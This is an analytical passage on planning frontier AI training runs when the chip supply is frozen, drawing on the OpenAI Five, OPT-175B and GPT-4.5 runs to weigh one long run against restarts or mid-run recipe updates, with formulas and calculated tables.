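### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The most detailed record of a training run that changed as it went is that of OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and the system played mostly against itself.

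The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, the researchers kept changing the network, the information it received and the actions it could take, and the game's publisher released new versions with different rules and items. Restarting training after each change would have cost too much, so the researchers developed a set of methods they called surgery, which converted the trained network to its new form without reducing its skill. They performed surgery more than twenty times, about once every two weeks.

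The largest operation, in August 2018, increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. The researchers doubled the size of its memory layer, whose outputs feed back into it at the next moment. They set the new connections to small random values because, if the connections had started at zero, all the new units would have stayed identical. They made these values as large as they could without noticeably weakening the system's play.

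When the researchers gave the network new inputs, they set the weights on those inputs to zero. They introduced new actions gradually, raising the share of training games that allowed them from none to all. After each change, they kept the learning rate at zero for several hours while the optimiser's running averages adjusted. These methods let them switch to a new version of the game eight days before OpenAI Five played the world champion team, OG.

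On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0. The researchers then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final network design and game version. Berner and colleagues report the results of both runs. (They measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and count only the work of updating the network.)

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days, spread over ten months | about two months |
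| Compute | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days up to the match, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Strength | Beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun became much stronger than the original system with a fifth of the compute. It was still improving when the researchers stopped it, while the original had levelled off. Compute in the original run was therefore less than a fifth as effective as compute used with the final recipe.

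Staleness explains only part of that gap. OpenAI Five did much of its training in unfinished versions of the game environment, and the researchers used the run to try out settings, some of which they later reversed. Rerun benefited from everything they had learned, including a recipe they wouldn't have had without the first run.

But some damage did build up in the network. Surgery couldn't easily remove parts, so the network kept receiving obsolete inputs, held constant. In one case, 128 parameters remained from an abandoned experiment. When a researcher happened to set them to zero, the system won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, an improvement that months of training hadn't produced.

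Training from scratch also caused problems for Rerun. It had access to a powerful item called Divine Rapier from the beginning, and using the item could make the system progressively worse. OpenAI Five got access to Divine Rapier only later, after other changes that may have made the item easier to learn to use.

Surgery was still much faster than restarting after every change. Twenty new runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although the researchers would probably have made fewer changes in that case. A single run with the final recipe would have been best, but nobody knew that recipe in advance.

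### How mid-run updates change the best length

Let p be the share of algorithmic progress that a developer can adopt during a run, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining share, 1 − p, stays fixed from the start. In a stock freeze, with N chips, the effective compute of a run from S to T is:

effective compute = N × e^((1 − p) × g × S) × ∫ e^(p × g × u) du, with u running from S to T

The first exponential is the part of the recipe that the developer chooses at the start. The one inside the integral is the part that keeps improving. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives:

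((1 − p) / p) × (e^(p × g × L) − 1) = 1

so L = −ln(1 − p) / (p × g)

As p approaches zero, this becomes 1/g, the length for a fixed recipe. As p approaches 1, L grows without limit, because a developer that can adopt everything mid-run gains nothing by waiting to start. The table uses algorithmic progress of 3× a year. (The last two columns compare effective compute with the best fixed-recipe run that ends on the same day. All figures are calculations.)

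| Share adopted mid-run (p) | Best length | Gain at 10.9 months | Gain at the best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 months | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 12.6 months | 14% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15.1 months | 30% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 22.0 months | 53% | 82% |

Most of the gain comes from the updates rather than the extra training time. At p = 0.5, extending the run from 10.9 to 15.1 months adds only about 5% to its effective compute. At p = 0.8, doubling the run's length adds 19%.

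No one has measured p directly, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits the savings behind nanochat into 8× from better data and 5× from better learning algorithms. If a developer could adopt all the data improvements mid-run and none of the others, p would be ln 8 / ln 40, or 0.56, and the best run would last 16 months. p could be much lower if the next big advance is a new architecture, as the Transformer was, or higher if most progress comes from data and reinforcement learning.

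### Does earlier training keep its value?

The formula assumes that an update never reduces the value of earlier training. Under this assumption, a month of training with the January recipe still counts in full in December, even after the developer has changed the data, the settings or the network.

None of the evidence fully supports this assumption. It seems closest to the truth when only the data change and the developer uses replay. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the continued model needed between 220 and 440 billion tokens to match the web-text performance of a new model trained on 220 billion. If it needed all 440 billion, and the whole difference came from older training losing a constant share of its value each year, that share would be about 11%. Liew and Kato's results suggest larger losses when a developer enlarges the model, and OpenAI Five shows that repeated changes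 to a network and its task can be very wasteful.

These losses can go into the formula. If earlier training loses value at a continuous rate δ while the developer updates the run, the best length becomes:

L = ln(1 + (p × g + δ) / ((1 − p) × g)) / (p × g + δ)

| Value lost per year | Best length at p = 0.5 | Best length at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.1 months | 22.0 months |
| 10% | 14.4 months | 20.7 months |
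| 50% | 11.4 months | 16.0 months |
| 90% | 7.7 months | 10.3 months |

(These are calculations for 3× progress in a stock freeze. For a loss of 10% a year, δ is −ln 0.9, or 0.105.)

If earlier training loses 10% of its value each year, the loss hardly matters. At p = 0.5, updates stop being worthwhile when the loss reaches about 50% a year, because a fixed recipe would then give just as much effective compute. At p = 0.8, the threshold is about 70%. A developer should therefore be quick to adopt faster code and better data, and much more cautious about changes to the network itself. It can test a risky change on a copy of the latest checkpoint, and compare the copy with the unchanged model after both have trained on the same number of tokens. A short test may miss the kind of slow damage that Liew and Kato found, which is another reason to keep old checkpoints.

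## Choosing between one long run and several shorter ones

A developer with a frozen stock of chips has to decide whether to keep training the model it has or start again with a better recipe. Suppose its stock stays constant and its deadline is 24 months away. It could:

- train one model for 24 months with today's recipe
- train a model for 12 months, then train a new one from scratch for 12 months with the recipe available by then
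- train a model for 12 months, then continue training it for another 12 with an improved recipe

### Three plans compared

The table gives the effective compute of the final model, in months of training with today's recipe. (These are calculations that ignore failures. The columns are yearly rates of algorithmic progress.)

| Plan | 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 24-month run | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
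| Two 12-month runs from scratch | 18 | 24 | 36 | 72 |
| One run, continued with a better recipe | up to 30 | up to 36 | up to 48 | up to 84 |

If training recipes become three times as efficient each year, a second 12-month run gives its model the equivalent of 12 × 3 = 36 months of training with the first recipe. Continuing the first run with the new recipe adds those 36 months to the 12 already done, for a total of 48.

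That figure is a maximum because it assumes that the first year's training keeps all its value and that the developer can adopt the whole year's progress without starting again. If the developer can adopt only half of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the second year counts for 12 × √3 = 21 months and the total is 33. Starting again would then be better. When progress is 3× a year, continuing is better only if the developer can adopt at least 63% of it, but at 1.5× a year, continuing is better even if the developer can adopt none.

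### The doubling rule

Let T be the whole period and G the factor by which methods improve during its first half. A single run gets T months of effective compute. A restart halfway leaves T/2 months at G times the efficiency, so it wins only if:

(T/2) × G > T, or G > 2

Restarting halfway is therefore better than one long run only if training methods more than double in efficiency during the first half. If efficiency grows 3× a year, it doubles every 7.6 months, so restarting is better for any period longer than about 15 months. At 1.5× a year, doubling takes 20.5 months, so the period has to be longer than 41 months. At 2× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the two plans are equally good over 24 months.

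If progress became linear after the freeze, starting at a 3× rate, methods would be 2.1 times as efficient after a year. The new model would get the equivalent of 25 months of training instead of 24, too small a gain to justify starting again.

The same reasoning works at any point in a run. If E months have passed and R remain, a restart beats carrying on unchanged when:

G > 1 + E/R

Here G compares the best available recipe with the one in the run. The table applies this to the 24-month period.

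| Months elapsed | Improvement needed | Improvement at 1.5× a year | Improvement at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14× | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| 6 | 1.33× | 1.22× | 1.73× |
| 12 | 2× | 1.5× | 3× |
| 18 | 4× | 1.8× | 5.2× |
| 21 | 8× | 2.0× | 6.8× |

At 1.5× a year, restarting is never worthwhile. At 3× a year, it is worthwhile for most of the period, but the developer does better by waiting past the point where the improvement first passes the threshold. A new run started in month 6 would get 31 months' worth of training, and one started in month 12 would get 36. The best time to restart is when the time left equals 1/g, which is month 13 at 3× a year.

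Until month 12, the three plans are nearly identical, because in each the developer trains one model with today's methods. They differ mainly in the model's size. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained for 24 months should have about 1.4 times as many parameters as one trained for 12. With the constants Epoch AI fitted to Hoffmann's runs, choosing the wrong one of these two sizes wastes only about 4% of the compute. The developer can therefore start training and choose between the plans a year later, when it knows how much methods have improved.

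### What the comparison leaves out

The first of two separate runs produces a finished model in month 12, and a run that is later continued can do the same. The developer can use that model, sell it and learn from users' complaints. A single 24-month run can also provide a finished model at that point if the developer uses about 1.2 months of computing to finish a copy of the partly trained model.

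The first run also teaches the developer things that no plan contains, just as the OpenAI Five run provided the recipe for Rerun.

A more serious omission is the danger of committing two years to a flawed recipe. Suppose a hidden flaw halves the value of every month of training, and methods improve 1.5× a year. A developer that never notices the flaw gets the equivalent of 12 months of unflawed training. One that finds it after 12 months and starts again with the improved methods gets 18. The doubling rule covers this case too, because a corrected recipe with a year's progress is three times as efficient as the flawed one. If the developer can instead fix the flaw and adopt the improved methods without restarting, it also keeps the 6 months' worth from the first year, for a total of 24.

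### How OPT-175B went wrong

When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, for example, its engineers constantly had to fix the training recipe, and the company published their 114-page logbook. Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022) summarises a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the developers. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months, and they calculated that the model needed 33 days of continuous training. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, changing settings and often changing them back.

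The main training run for OPT-175B began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, according to the web notes *OPT-175B*. It took 56 to 63 days, depending on how one counts, and the chips were training for 52–59% of that time. Hardware failures caused many of the interruptions.

The training recipe also caused problems. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the loss repeatedly shot up instead of falling. Each time, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update, and once switched to a simpler optimiser, but it soon stopped making progress and they switched back.

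Small experiments gave the engineers limited warning of problems. Zhang said that many were hard to reproduce at a smaller scale, and the engineers found a 66-billion-parameter model even less stable than the large one. The @Scale conference series lists the difficulty of transferring small-scale results as a topic of another talk on the project.

Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook as a reason to expect shorter runs, since a serious bug can force a developer to throw away a half-finished model. But the logbook also supports longer runs. If a new recipe needs a month of false starts regardless of run length, that month is a quarter of a four-month schedule and only 4% of a 24-month one. A developer that restarts halfway would lose that month twice.

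### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried to find its mistakes earlier. In a 2025 talk, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they had begun work about a year before the training run, according to Deciphr AI's summary notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. They did what one speaker called "very large de-risking runs" (quoted in the web notes *GPT-4.5*), which were test runs big enough to expose problems that small ones would miss. The team also checked whether the benefit of each new feature persisted as models grew.

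The run still started with many unresolved problems. Early on, training was so slow that the estimated completion time was around two years. The estimate fell as the engineers fixed problems, and some changes they made during the run helped more than they had expected.

One bug caused a crash every hundred or every thousand steps, which would have been easy to dismiss. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, a simple summation function in the PyTorch software library. Fixing it also resolved several faults that had seemed unrelated.

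A team member estimated that things that looked very bad turned out to be fine about half the time. A developer that abandoned a run at the first worrying sign would therefore throw away a lot of good training.

The team also reported that failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new, and became much rarer later. A developer in a stock freeze would avoid most of these early failures because its engineers would already know the machines.

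GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model's capabilities already lagged behind competitors'. This is only weak evidence against long training runs, because about half of the two-year project was preparation before the run began. But preparation also delays a model's release, so a plan for two 12-month runs should include the preparation for both.

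### What pilot runs can and cannot predict

A pilot run tests a training recipe on a smaller model or less data before the full run. With several pilots of different sizes, the developer can fit a scaling law to their losses and extrapolate it to forecast the full model's loss.

Small pilot runs can predict the results of a much larger run very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. For a 24-month run, a pilot using that fraction of the compute would occupy the developer's whole cluster for about 18 hours.

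The forecasts are less reliable when the training recipe changes. König and colleagues note that several research groups found their scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Loss is also easier to predict than scores on particular tasks, and an ability that appears only in large models can't show up in a small pilot. Running more pilots of the same size doesn't solve this, because only a larger run can confirm the extrapolation.

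Pilot runs can even lead developers to choose the wrong data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data recipes with a 125-million-parameter model, then compared the ranking with results from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each recipe. When the small model was trained at an ordinary learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. For one pair of datasets, raising the learning rate slightly reversed their order.

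The problem arose because researchers usually give every dataset the same settings to make the comparison fair, but each dataset has its own best settings, which the developer would look for in a full run. Wang and colleagues found that a very low learning rate largely solved this, raising the correlation between the rankings from small and large models above 0.95. Each update is then so small that its effect depends almost entirely on whether the data push the model in a useful direction, and less on the curvature of the loss. They tested models of up to 1 billion parameters, so it isn't certain that the method works for models a thousand times larger.

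Developers can catch more problems with pilot runs of increasing size. Google tested settings for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on a 62-billion-parameter version, according to Teague. The test did not settle how to adjust the learning rate for the larger model, and the full run had sudden jumps in loss. The engineers dealt with these by restarting from a point before each jump and skipping a few batches of data.

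For a 24-month run, pilots with 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/30 of the full compute would take about 32 days in total. The developer could use the first two to forecast the third, and a large error would point to a problem that grows with scale. The pilots take up 4.4% of the period, which is worthwhile if they have at least a 9% chance of preventing a flaw that would halve the value of the run. At 3× progress the delay does no harm, because a 24-month run starts too early anyway.

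### When rivals can start later

If a freeze affects everyone, a rival that starts later won't have better chips, but it could have better methods. If methods improve 3× a year, a rival that trains only during the second year could match the developer's 24-month run with two thirds as many chips. At 1.5× a year, it would need a third more chips than the developer has. The rival also has to know the better methods, which is less likely if companies keep them secret. A developer that adopts better methods during its run is harder to overtake.

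If only one developer is frozen, the original argument of Sevilla and colleagues returns: a long run loses to one that starts later on better hardware. Suppose two developers have the same stock of chips today. One is frozen and starts a 24-month run, while the other trains for four months at a time, and its computing power keeps growing 2.5× a year. The table shows when one of these four-month runs could first match the 24-month run. (These are calculations. Each four-month run uses the chips and recipe available when it starts.)

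| Situation | Algorithmic progress | A four-month run catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| Only one developer is frozen | 3× a year | month 15 |
| Both are frozen | 3× a year | month 24 |
| Both are frozen | 1.5× a year | month 57 |

In the first case, the long run is obsolete nine months before it ends. Shorter runs wouldn't make up for the missing chips, but they would let the developer with frozen hardware release models while its chip stock was still close to its rival's. After a year, it has largely lost the chance to compete on training compute.

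### The commercial case for short runs

Runs of three or four months let a company release a new model several times a year. Each release attracts attention, brings in revenue and uses a recent recipe, and a failed run costs a few months instead of two years. The next table shows the effective compute of the newest finished model under two schedules. (These are calculations for a stock freeze, with every run starting from scratch.)

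| Month | 4-month runs, 3× progress | 12-month runs, 3× progress | 4-month runs, 1.5× progress | 12-month runs, 1.5× progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | none yet | 4 | none yet |
| 8 | 5.8 | none yet | 4.6 | none yet |
| 12 | 8.3 | 12 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 24 | 25 | 36 | 7.9 | 18 |

At 3× a year, the commercial argument for short runs is strong. The sixth four-month run produces a slightly better model than a single 24-month run would, and customers also get five earlier models. Between months 16 and 24, a company doing four-month runs also has a model at least as good as that of a company doing 12-month runs.

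At 1.5× a year, the last short run gets less than half as much effective compute as the second 12-month run, and a third as much as a single 24-month run. A company that used only short runs would release models often, but each would be only slightly better than the one before. Once rivals started finishing longer runs, frequent releases would no longer make up for the difference.

Short runs also multiply the preparation work. OpenAI needed hundreds of people and almost all of its effort for GPT-4.5, and no company could repeat that every four months. Many short runs take less work to prepare because they change little, but they also gain little from starting over. Continuing one run with regular releases gives a company much of the same commercial benefit as several short runs.

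The cost of serving customers favours short runs. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 24-month run trains a model with 2.4 times as many parameters as a four-month run does. The computing power needed to use an ordinary model grows roughly in proportion to its size. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o. A developer short of chips could limit this cost by training a smaller model on more data, if it has enough.

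### A procedure for planning and reviewing the run

1. Estimate how much recipes have improved in the past year at the scale of the planned run, tuning the old and new ones separately. For a 24-month period, an improvement of less than 2× favours one long run, and a larger one favours starting later or restarting.
2. Estimate how much of that improvement could join a run under way, when chips might return, and what the chips could earn in other uses.
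3. Run pilots of increasing size, and record a forecast of the full run's loss month by month before it starts.
4. Choose a model size between the best ones for 12 and 24 months, and a learning-rate schedule without a fixed end date. Leave some slack for interruptions that have nothing to do with the recipe, such as the security overhaul after which OpenAI resumed frontier training in October 2026, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
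5. Review the run after a month, again after about a quarter of its planned length, and then every three months.

The first review should catch the kind of instability that affected OPT-175B. By the second, the loss curve is much more informative. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), researchers could identify the best batch size after 25% of training, and they propose predicting final losses from runs that are 30% complete. This worked when they adjusted weight decay to suit each batch size. When they held weight decay fixed, the curves crossed and the loss partway through was a poor predictor of the final loss. After the second review, three months is long enough for training recipes to improve by about 30%, assuming they improve 3× a year.

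| What the review finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Loss matches the forecast, and no recipe is much better | Continue |
| Loss is well above the forecast | Look for a bug, and return to an earlier checkpoint if necessary |
| Loss on unseen text has stopped falling | Change the data or weight decay, or finish the run |
| A better recipe works as an update | Change the run |
| A better recipe needs a new start and passes the threshold | Stop and restart when the time left is 1/g |
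| New chips are arriving | Recalculate the threshold |
| Methods have slowed and the deadline can move | Consider extending the run |

A flattening loss curve is not in itself a reason to stop. With the constants used above, extending a run from 12 to 24 months lowers the avoidable part of the loss by only about 12%, so even a healthy curve looks almost flat by then. The developer should instead track the gap between the curve and the forecast, measured on text that can't have entered the training data. OpenAI's team used the company's internal code for this and considered it their best test.

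Evidence that a new recipe is better should come from the developer's own comparisons. A rival's stronger model isn't enough. König and colleagues point out that newer models differ in their data as well as their design, and that their data often resemble the benchmarks more closely. The developer also needs to test the recipe in two ways: on a copy of the current checkpoint, to measure its value as an update, and in a comparison of models trained from scratch, to decide whether to restart.

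If new chips multiply computing power by H, and the developer can move the current run onto them, a restart wins when:

G > 1 + E/(H × R)

If a developer doubles its chips halfway through a 24-month run, the improvement needed to justify restarting falls from 2× to 1.5×. If the chips are still a few months away, the developer should keep training and decide whether to restart when they arrive.

Extending a run makes sense when no available recipe passes the threshold for the new deadline. But after 24 months, each further month adds about 4% to the run's compute, so even modest earnings from other uses of the chips could be worth more than the extension.
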